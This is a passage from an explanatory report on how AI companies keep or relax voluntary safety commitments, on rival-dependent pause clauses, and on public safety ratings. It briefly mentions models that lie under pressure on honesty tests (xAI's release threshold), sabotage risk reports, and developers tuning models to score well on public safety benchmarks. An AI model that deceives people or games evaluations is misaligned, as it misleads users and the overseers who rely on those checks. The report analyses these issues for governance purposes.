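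The three explanations therefore fit different periods. Reputation may explain why OpenAI produced its first framework so quickly, government deadlines may explain the rush to publish frameworks in early 2025, and law may explain the form of the documents that companies have published since.

### How far did companies keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept promises first made in 2023. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and reporting their limitations.

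Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple did worst, with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, where the average was about 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

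Some of these scores are misleading. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, so a company that protects its weights well could score low if it has good reason not to describe how. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models could do, which is also a way to advertise them.

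The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. Inflection was the only early signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and it scored 36.7%. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, but Inflection is an unusual case because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

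The forum's six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies 40.7%. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, so it may have helped good practice spread among its members. But its members also include the richest developers, which can afford more safety work and more people to write about it. The study doesn't show how much of this work the companies would have done without making any commitments.

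Companies kept the Seoul commitments unevenly too. The signatories, who eventually numbered 20, promised to define intolerable levels of risk, explain what they would do if a model reached one, and not develop or deploy the model if they couldn't reduce the risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The 12 that had published one were vague about the central promise, which was to define intolerable risk. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on this, because many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

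*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework. At that time, Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission outside reviews. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to several lapses in its first year under its framework. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A company that reports its lapses can therefore look worse than one that reports nothing, and it can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

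The most serious test so far was OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August 2026. The company's framework required it to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The rule seems to have constrained OpenAI somewhat, since Astra was its next major product.

OpenAI decided for itself when Astra had reached the threshold and which safeguards were good enough. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, placed an OpenAI model in the Critical category for the first time, and the company released Astra two days later. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it would have waited much longer if the safeguards had taken longer to build.

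OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. That would extend the checks from finished models to training, where OpenAI's recent accidents had happened. OpenAI described its guidelines as early and requiring a full safety argument as an aspiration.

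### Promises that depend on rivals

Most promises to hold back include an exception in case competitors don't. METR suggested one in its original 2023 outline, so that cautious companies would not simply fall behind reckless ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

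OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later. It said it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Google DeepMind had written that same year that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

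A clause like OpenAI's can spread low standards from one developer to others. Suppose that safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and that two established developers have scores of 8 and 7 when a newcomer releases an equally dangerous model with a score of 2. The clause would allow both established developers to drop to 3, since they would still be more protective than the newcomer. This could happen even if neither wanted to lower its standards and nobody was persuaded that low standards were safe.

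The condition about overall risk may not prevent this. Once criminals can use the newcomer's model, a second poorly guarded model adds little danger, and a third adds even less. Each company can truthfully say that weakening its safeguards hardly matters. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could collectively weaken their standards if they measure risk against their competitors.

Anthropic rewrote its exception in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the general promise to pause if the company can't make its models acceptably safe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now makes some modest promises whatever its rivals do, and three that depend on them:

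- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

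The last promise could help good practice spread, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy it. The other two are harder to trigger because, as Anthropic admits, it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Williams and Freund observe that the old policy started with strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals were careless, whereas the new one starts with looser requirements that Anthropic tightens if rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic therefore keeps the looser requirements when it has poor evidence about rivals.

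The companies' clauses also differ in how many rivals it takes to trigger them. OpenAI can consider lowering its safeguards if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' caution, and to delay if it can't, only if every competitor with comparable models is careful, so one careless competitor can release it from that promise.

These clauses make public statements about rivals unusually important. If Anthropic praised its competitors' safeguards as strong, it would provide evidence that it had to match them, so its policy gives it a reason to praise them sparingly. OpenAI would have to establish that a rival had been careless before it could relax its own rules, so criticism of a rival could become a step towards relaxing them. Neither company has publicly used its clause this way. Outside evaluators could reduce the problem by reporting on every developer's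 safeguards, because a company would then have less freedom to adopt whichever opinion of its rivals suited it.

Reactions to Anthropic's change were mostly unfriendly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, blamed the companies for the race. He told Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

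Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, then became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could require expensive safeguards or a pause. But many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

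OpenAI's proposals of September 2026 would add requirements, so it, at least, hasn't visibly followed Anthropic in dropping promises to hold back. Anthropic also continued to hold back after it stopped promising to. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in November it delayed pretraining although no accident had forced it to. If no rule required that delay, Anthropic arguably deserves more credit for it than for keeping a promise, but it can also end the delay more easily. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has its appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

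### Does blame work better than praise?

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, both criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without safety results in July 2025. Barak called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", but said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor.

The following month, xAI published a report on Grok 4's safety tests and the final version of its framework. Public criticism seems to have worked here, while praise from a rival has produced no equally prompt result. Criticism had a practical advantage because Marks and Barak were complaining about a missing document. Anyone could verify the complaint, and xAI could answer it by publishing the document.

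But xAI had other reasons to publish in August. It was three months late with the framework. Grok had caused a scandal in July by posting antisemitic messages, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August, two days after xAI said it would sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code. The framework was also less demanding than the critics might have hoped. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model was that it lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure.

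Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has also criticized Anthropic, arguing that its evaluations were not good enough to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Some of the evidence for this view came from Anthropic, which wrote in February 2026 that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. To compensate, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

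Two weeks after that statement, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one in its new policy. Brown's criticism probably did not cause this, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Still, a company can respond to a complaint about a test by improving the test or by changing the rule that made it necessary, and outsiders should check which it has done.

Other companies also learn different lessons from the two cases. Critics faulted xAI for publishing nothing, which it could fix by publishing. Brown could criticize Anthropic's evaluations because Anthropic had disclosed them, along with its doubts about them. If rivals mostly use such disclosures to attack the company that made them, companies will learn to disclose less. Rivals might prevent this by giving a company some credit for admitting a weakness, even if they then criticize the weakness.

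An employee who criticizes a rival is also much less likely to seem disloyal than Helen Toner was, because the criticism helps their own company. That probably makes criticism more common than praise, but easier to dismiss. In Han and colleagues' simulated race, punishment mostly worked at least as well as reward, but punishment in the simulation always slowed the offender down. A hostile social media post slows a rival only if recruits, customers or officials believe it.

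### When three companies stopped selling facial recognition

Restraint can spread quickly when the public is paying attention, as it did in 2020. On 8 June, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later, Amazon barred police for one year from using its Rekognition software. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing it.

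These companies did not need to praise each other to act alike. Civil rights groups had been campaigning against the technology for years, and the protests after Floyd's death put pressure on all three at once. IBM's announcement may have made it harder for the other two to stay silent. As with the AI pauses of 2026, the order of events doesn't show how much the others were responding to a rival and how much to a shared crisis.

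The companies also gave up little by holding back. IBM had only a small facial recognition business, and Microsoft said it had not sold the technology to American police departments. Amazon gave up more, since some police forces were already using Rekognition, but it initially promised only a one-year pause. A frontier developer that delays its main product for six weeks may lose more than any of these companies did.

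The promises lasted longer than sceptics might have expected. Congress passed no law, and in 2021 Amazon extended its ban until further notice. But specialist companies such as Clearview AI kept selling to police, so the market continued even though the three companies had reduced their part in it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had warned that if responsible companies left the market, less responsible ones would take it over. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

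Some politicians also treated the restraint as wrongdoing. After Microsoft's announcement, President Trump shared a post calling for the company to be barred from federal contracts. The call led to no action, unlike the threats against Anthropic in 2026.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The accord is voluntary in the sense that no law obliged them to sign it.

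On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

This improves in some respects on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, publicly verifiable and tailored to the companies making them. A deadline for hiring an auditor is precise, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has met it. Whether they can also check the auditor's findings will depend on how much the companies publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first outside assessors, but they may not qualify as auditors under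 the Accord.

It is also unclear how voluntary the Accord is. A company that misses the December deadline faces no specific legal penalty, but the same administration tried to shut Anthropic out of government work after it refused the Pentagon's terms, so executives may reasonably doubt that they are free to refuse. This pressure could produce compliance that a purely voluntary promise would not, but it also makes compliance weaker evidence of good character. If all six companies hire auditors in December, recruits and rivals will learn little about which of them would have done so without the pressure.

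Another problem is that the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may be hiring people to check controls that nobody has defined yet.

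## Do public safety ratings change what developers do?

Developers can choose not to mention a rival's restraint, but an organization that rates every developer has to judge each one. In the worked game, credit from such an outsider could end the race even when neither developer trusted the other. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has argued for driving a "race to the top" on safety among AI companies, and the institute has published grades for them since December 2024. Ratings seem to have led some companies to publish information they had kept private. There is little sign that ratings have led any company to delay a model, and none of the three main ratings measures whether a developer has done so.

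### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on a scale from A+ to F. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, then graded the domains they knew best. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer can give the most weight to a promise to pause and another to audits. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

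The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode. Encode's chief strategy officer published the complaints about Anthropic that Amodei answered in October.

The nonprofit SaferAI scores companies only on their frontier safety frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, weighted their 65 criteria by importance but gave equal weight to the four areas the criteria cover (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk). A definite commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can see why it lost marks and how to raise its score. The team also disclosed that SaferAI had helped one company, G42, write its framework, which came third with 24%.

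Stanford University's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, not how safe they are. The disclosures ranged from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers. The researchers asked each company for a report on itself and compiled the information themselves for the six, including Anthropic, that didn't provide one. The average score was 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

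The table shows the July 2026 grades alongside those from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and SaferAI's scores. SaferAI published its scores before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

| Developer | Safety grade, December 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
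| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No framework |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No framework |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Some of the changes were tiny; OpenAI, for example, lost the plus from its grade because its score fell by 0.03. The institute had added a new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the two editions are not exactly comparable.

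SaferAI's scores barely moved either. In an earlier round in 2025, it had given Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and xAI 18%.

### Did developers respond?

The clearest response came in 2024, in the second edition of the Stanford index. The first edition relied on what companies had already made public, but the second asked them to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new, and the average company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators. The index almost certainly caused these disclosures, because the companies made them in reports they wrote for it. Some took little effort, such as a statement that the company had not used human labour to create its training data.

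The average score fell back to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall occurred because Stanford had made several indicators stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and had added low-scoring companies such as xAI. But a harder test doesn't explain well why the losses varied so much, with Amazon losing 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

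Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, the index works more by embarrassing companies than by giving them credit. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one cares about transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

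The Future of Life Institute's grades may have helped persuade Anthropic to publish a whistleblowing policy. In July 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised OpenAI as the only company to have published its policy. That month AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, launched a campaign urging the others to do the same. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the index when it named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral as companies without a public policy. According to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic then told the institute that it planned to share more soon. It published a policy in December.

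One would expect this order of events if the grade had mattered, but Anthropic had other reasons to publish. More than 35 people and groups had signed AIWI's appeal. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls Anthropic the first AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. But California's SB 53, which requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns, took effect about two weeks later. OpenAI's policy can't have been a response to the institute's grades, because it came out in October 2024, before the first index. It followed a damaging public row, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

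The other three companies that the campaign named had still not published a policy by summer 2026. Google DeepMind had little to gain from publishing, because it described its policy in the institute's survey and scored 5.6 out of 10 for quality, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7.

Publishing a policy also changes what a company discloses, but may not change how it treats whistleblowers. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI says that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the victim had first reported the problem internally. Employees therefore need to know whether a channel is safe to use, which they can't learn from a policy's wording. Meta's policy scored a respectable 4.7, but the institute's reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic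 has promised to monitor how well its policy works, and the results, if published, would be better evidence of its conduct than the policy itself.

Companies have not become noticeably more willing to answer the institute's questions. Five of eight answered the survey for the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine answered the following summer. xAI had stopped answering, and its overall grade fell to an F. Its grade for current harms was already an F, so the drop came from other domains, such as governance and information sharing, where a company loses marks for saying nothing. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

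Meta's improvement is just as hard to interpret. The company had published a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines were approaching, and reviewers noticed its new interest in extreme risks after a change of leadership. Either the deadlines or the new leadership could explain the improvement without the index.

### Would a delay improve a grade?

None of the institute's 37 indicators covers whether a developer delayed a release or paused training. Reviewers could still take a delay into account, because the institute leaves the weighting to them. The latest edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so reviewers could consider Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos but not the pauses that followed.

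Refusing to allow a particular use of its AI has a better chance of improving a company's grade, because one of the new indicators covers military work. Reviewers praised Anthropic for its limits on domestic surveillance but criticized it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A company that accepts military work and refuses part of it may therefore get more criticism than one with no military customers. That is reasonable if the work did harm, but it means the grade doesn't measure what the company gave up by refusing.

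Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after it abandoned its general promise to pause, so it did not obviously lose marks for dropping the promise. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. Other reviewers may have given more weight to the new framework's detail and its provision for outside review. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much any reviewer deducted for the lost promise.

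SaferAI gives companies marks for promising to pause but none for pausing. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 would earn nothing, because no written commitment required it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can also score well and then break its commitments. In their example, xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. xAI published its final framework the next month without those limits.

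A developer can lose points on the Stanford index for withholding a model out of caution, because the index has one indicator for releasing a model's weights and another for releasing the code to train and run it. OpenAI would have scored lower on such an index in 2019 for withholding GPT-2. These indicators are a sensible way to measure transparency, but using the index as a safety score would sometimes penalize a company for being careful.

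### What happened to polluters and heart surgeons

Ratings have changed conduct in other industries. In 2010, the management researchers Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel published a study of several hundred American companies with environmental ratings from KLD, a firm that advised socially responsible investors. KLD had recently begun rating some companies that had not expected it, so the researchers could observe their reactions. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and from those that could improve cheaply.

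In 2015, the sociologists Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated companies cut their toxic emissions more when more of their peers were also rated. AI ratings should benefit from this effect, since the Future of Life Institute grades nearly every frontier developer.

Both studies looked at pollution, which a company can't reduce by rewriting a policy. Hospital report cards show what can happen when the people being rated have more influence over the measure. Around 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill its patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues, who worked with the state on the programme, reported that the adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But hospitals also began to record many more of the conditions that mark a patient as high-risk, which lowers the adjusted rate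 even if just as many patients die.

Surgeons could also improve their figures by avoiding the sickest patients. In 2003, David Dranove and three other economists compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which had similar report cards, with those in other states. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also shifted surgery towards healthier people. On balance, health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

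A developer could similarly keep its most dangerous model inside the company and submit a safer one to the raters. The Future of Life Institute assesses each company's flagship model, and its reviewers complained that nobody examines internal use closely enough. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. It said outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use. Withholding a dangerous model from release can also be restraint, as it was with Mythos, so a rating that covers only released models could fail to distinguish a cautious company from an evasive one.

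### Do AI ratings meet the same conditions?

Investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares. There is no comparable evidence that recruits, customers or investors act on AI safety ratings. Journalists read them but tend to report the failures. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* put the worst grade in its headline, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with weakened promises rather than Anthropic's first place.

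Governments have made the clearest use of public safety ratings. Wan and colleagues report that the first Stanford index contributed to the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress. Ratings can affect even companies that don't care about their scores, because legislators may turn the indicators into legal requirements.

Pressure from customers may help explain the Stanford scores. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask their suppliers for this kind of information. But none of the three is a frontier developer, so they may also have fewer secrets to protect.

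Many of the improvements that raters ask for require little sacrifice. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy or put an executive in charge of risk without delaying anything. Yet most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed name no such executive. If companies don't make even these improvements, the sacrifice involved probably isn't the main obstacle. They may not expect anyone important to reward them for a better score. Ratings are even less likely to produce a delay, which requires a far greater sacrifice than appointing an executive.

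Chatterji and Toffel's finding about regulated industries is more encouraging. As state laws on frontier AI take effect, a bad grade could draw the attention of a regulator that can impose fines, and companies may then take their grades more seriously than they did in 2025.

AI ratings are also easier to game than measures of pollution. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. One of its indicators is whether a company has answered the institute's survey. Developers can train their models to do well on the publicly available safety benchmarks it uses. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies may make strong commitments mainly to help their reputations. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could give raters better evidence. But if raters gave points for delays, companies would have a reason to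 claim they finished models earlier than they did.

### The best of a poor group

None of the three ratings formally grades on a curve, though some people object that ratings make the least bad company look good. The institute gives its reviewers absolute standards, and no company has scored above a C+ overall in the last three editions of its rating. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+.

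Reviewers may still judge a company partly by comparing it with its competitors. The institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, but it gave Anthropic a B- (2.7 out of 4.3), while SaferAI gave it 34%. The two assessed different versions of the framework, and a letter grade doesn't convert neatly into a percentage. But SaferAI borrowed its standards from other high-risk industries, and Anthropic compares much better with other AI companies than with companies in industries such as aviation.

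A company can also advertise its rank and leave out its grade. One of the institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Rank helps a recruit choose among frontier developers, but it is much less useful to an official deciding whether any of them is safe enough. A leader can also stay in front without improving, as long as its rivals don't catch up. Anthropic's score slipped in the edition after it dropped its promise to pause, but its lead over OpenAI grew from 0.36 to 0.38 points.

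## What does research on corporate responsibility predict?

Economists and management researchers have studied how companies in older industries responded over decades to competitors that cut pollution or treated their workers better. They have much better data than anyone has on AI developers. They have rarely looked at public praise between rivals, but their work helps explain when good conduct spreads and why companies sometimes hide it.

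### Copying a competitor

It is hard to prove that companies copy each other's good conduct, because competitors face the same laws, customers and scandals and may all improve at once. The AI pauses of 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, avoided this problem by using shareholder votes. Shareholders of American companies often propose that management do more about pollution, diversity or working conditions. A company where 80% of votes favour such a proposal probably differs in many ways from one where 10% do. But when a proposal gets 51% or 49%, chance could easily have reversed the result. If competitors of companies where a proposal narrowly passed then behave differently from competitors of companies where one narrowly failed, the vote is the most likely cause.

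The 2017 working paper *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* covers shareholder votes on responsibility proposals from 1997 to 2011 and 3,452 competitors of the companies that held them. In May 2010, for example, a proposal to cut greenhouse gas emissions passed at the power company IDACORP with 51.2% of the vote, while one on carbon dioxide failed at the coal company Massey Energy with 45.6%. A year after a narrow vote, competitors scored 0.16 points higher on KLD's responsibility ratings if the proposal had passed than if it had failed. The scale runs from −4 to +4, but most companies score close to the average, so the difference is more than a third of a standard deviation. Similar companies that sold different products showed no significant difference.

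The main estimate used 135 votes within about 16 percentage points of the 50% line, so some were not very close. But the estimate adjusted for the general relationship between support and later ratings, and the result held when Cao and colleagues halved the range. They also checked that the two groups of competitors had been similar in size, debt, profitability and ratings before the vote.

Competitors tended to copy the specific practice. After a vote about the environment, for example, only their environmental scores rose significantly. The response was stronger when their products were similar and when the company carried out the non-binding proposal. But the competitors mostly added good deeds, such as recycling programmes, and did not measurably reduce the harms that KLD counted separately, such as hazardous waste. A pause in training is closer to reducing a harm than to starting a programme,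 so this study gives more reason to expect developers to copy a rival's safety report than its six-week delay.

The competitors didn't need praise to copy, and investors' reactions suggest why praise might be scarce. Over the three days around a narrow vote, competitors' shares did 0.58 percentage points worse if the proposal passed than if it failed. Hao Liang, one of the researchers, called this "bad news for rival firms" (Sim 2018). A company has little reason to praise something its investors see as a threat. The shares of companies in a formal alliance with the voting company did 1.17 points better if the proposal passed, and these partners' ratings rose almost twice as much as competitors' did. Google, which competes with Anthropic and invests in it, could react either way.

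In 2017 the researchers thought competitors copied mostly because of herding, since the competitors lost market share and did not seem to have worked out whether copying would be profitable. But in the published version, they called the copying a strategic response to a competitive threat, because share prices fell most at companies that would struggle to catch up. *Peer Effects of Commitment to ESG Goals* (Liang and Teo, 2021) gives the example of a manufacturer that adopts cleaner technology and attracts socially conscious customers, which pushes its competitors to follow.

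If the later explanation is right, a developer will copy a rival's restraint only if it fears losing something to that rival. Amodei's race to the top works the same way, except that the developer fears losing recruits rather than customers. Public credit could speed up this race by making more recruits aware of the restraint, but a developer that gave credit would be helping its competitor recruit.

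Customers may have more influence than competitors. Liang and Teo describe a study of 34,117 pairs of corporate customers and suppliers in 50 countries, in which customers raised their suppliers' standards but not the reverse. A large buyer of AI services could insist on certain safeguards without having to weigh the risk of helping a competitor.

### Paying for a competitor's accident

A developer can also have a selfish reason to want safer rivals. On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. A vice-president of Dow Chemical later said companies had learned that if one of them had an accident, "all of us would be hurt", however well the others performed. Researchers call such a shared reputation a "reputation commons", because any member can damage it, as any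 user can damage a shared fishery or forest.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and found 92 suitable accidents at chemical plants and refineries that had injured or killed someone. They tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical businesses for five days after each accident and compared them with prices predicted from the general market's movements. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the average reduction was 1.1%. After that, the effect was negligible.

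Barnett and King attribute the recovery to Responsible Care, a programme that the American industry's trade association launched in late 1989. Members invited the public into their plants, told neighbours about the risks and helped each other respond to accidents. The government had also recently begun to collect data on plants' toxic emissions, so the programme wasn't the only new source of information. But besides the timing, Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry after the programme began.

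Members of the programme were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies. Because everyone benefited, companies had a reason to free-ride, yet members still joined. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, found evidence that they joined to sustain a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than to gain a members-only benefit. Large and well-known companies were especially likely to join. This is encouraging for AI because there are few frontier developers and they are well known.

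A shared reputation also gives a developer more reason to praise a rival. In the two-developer game, A's payoff is 2 higher if B holds back, whatever A does. If praising B lowers A's payoff by 0.3, A makes up that loss on average if the praise makes B at least 15 percentage points more likely to hold back next time. Suppose people would also blame A for accidents caused by B's rushing, and that this would lower A's payoff by another 1. An increase of 10 points would then be enough.

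But a developer could also make its rivals safer by sharing its safety methods or lobbying for a law. And when companies share a reputation, praise can protect the rival more than the company that gives it. The public blames a whole industry partly because it can't tell careful companies from careless ones, and praise helps people tell them apart. If OpenAI vouched for Anthropic's caution, people might be less likely to blame Anthropic for an accident at OpenAI, but OpenAI would be as exposed as before to blame for an accident at Anthropic.

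When one company misbehaves, the public sometimes blames some of its competitors more than others. A study by the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues found that sales of other German cars fell in the United States after regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests in 2015. People may likewise group AI developers by country, or group together those that talk most about safety. Amodei insisted that the attack on Hugging Face was not just OpenAI's failure, which makes sense if he expected people to associate Anthropic with the attack anyway.

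### Better reputations without cleaner plants

Responsible Care improved the industry's reputation more than its members' conduct. It required members to follow more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

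King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, started out dirtier than other companies and improved no faster. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. The rest of the industry did improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined.

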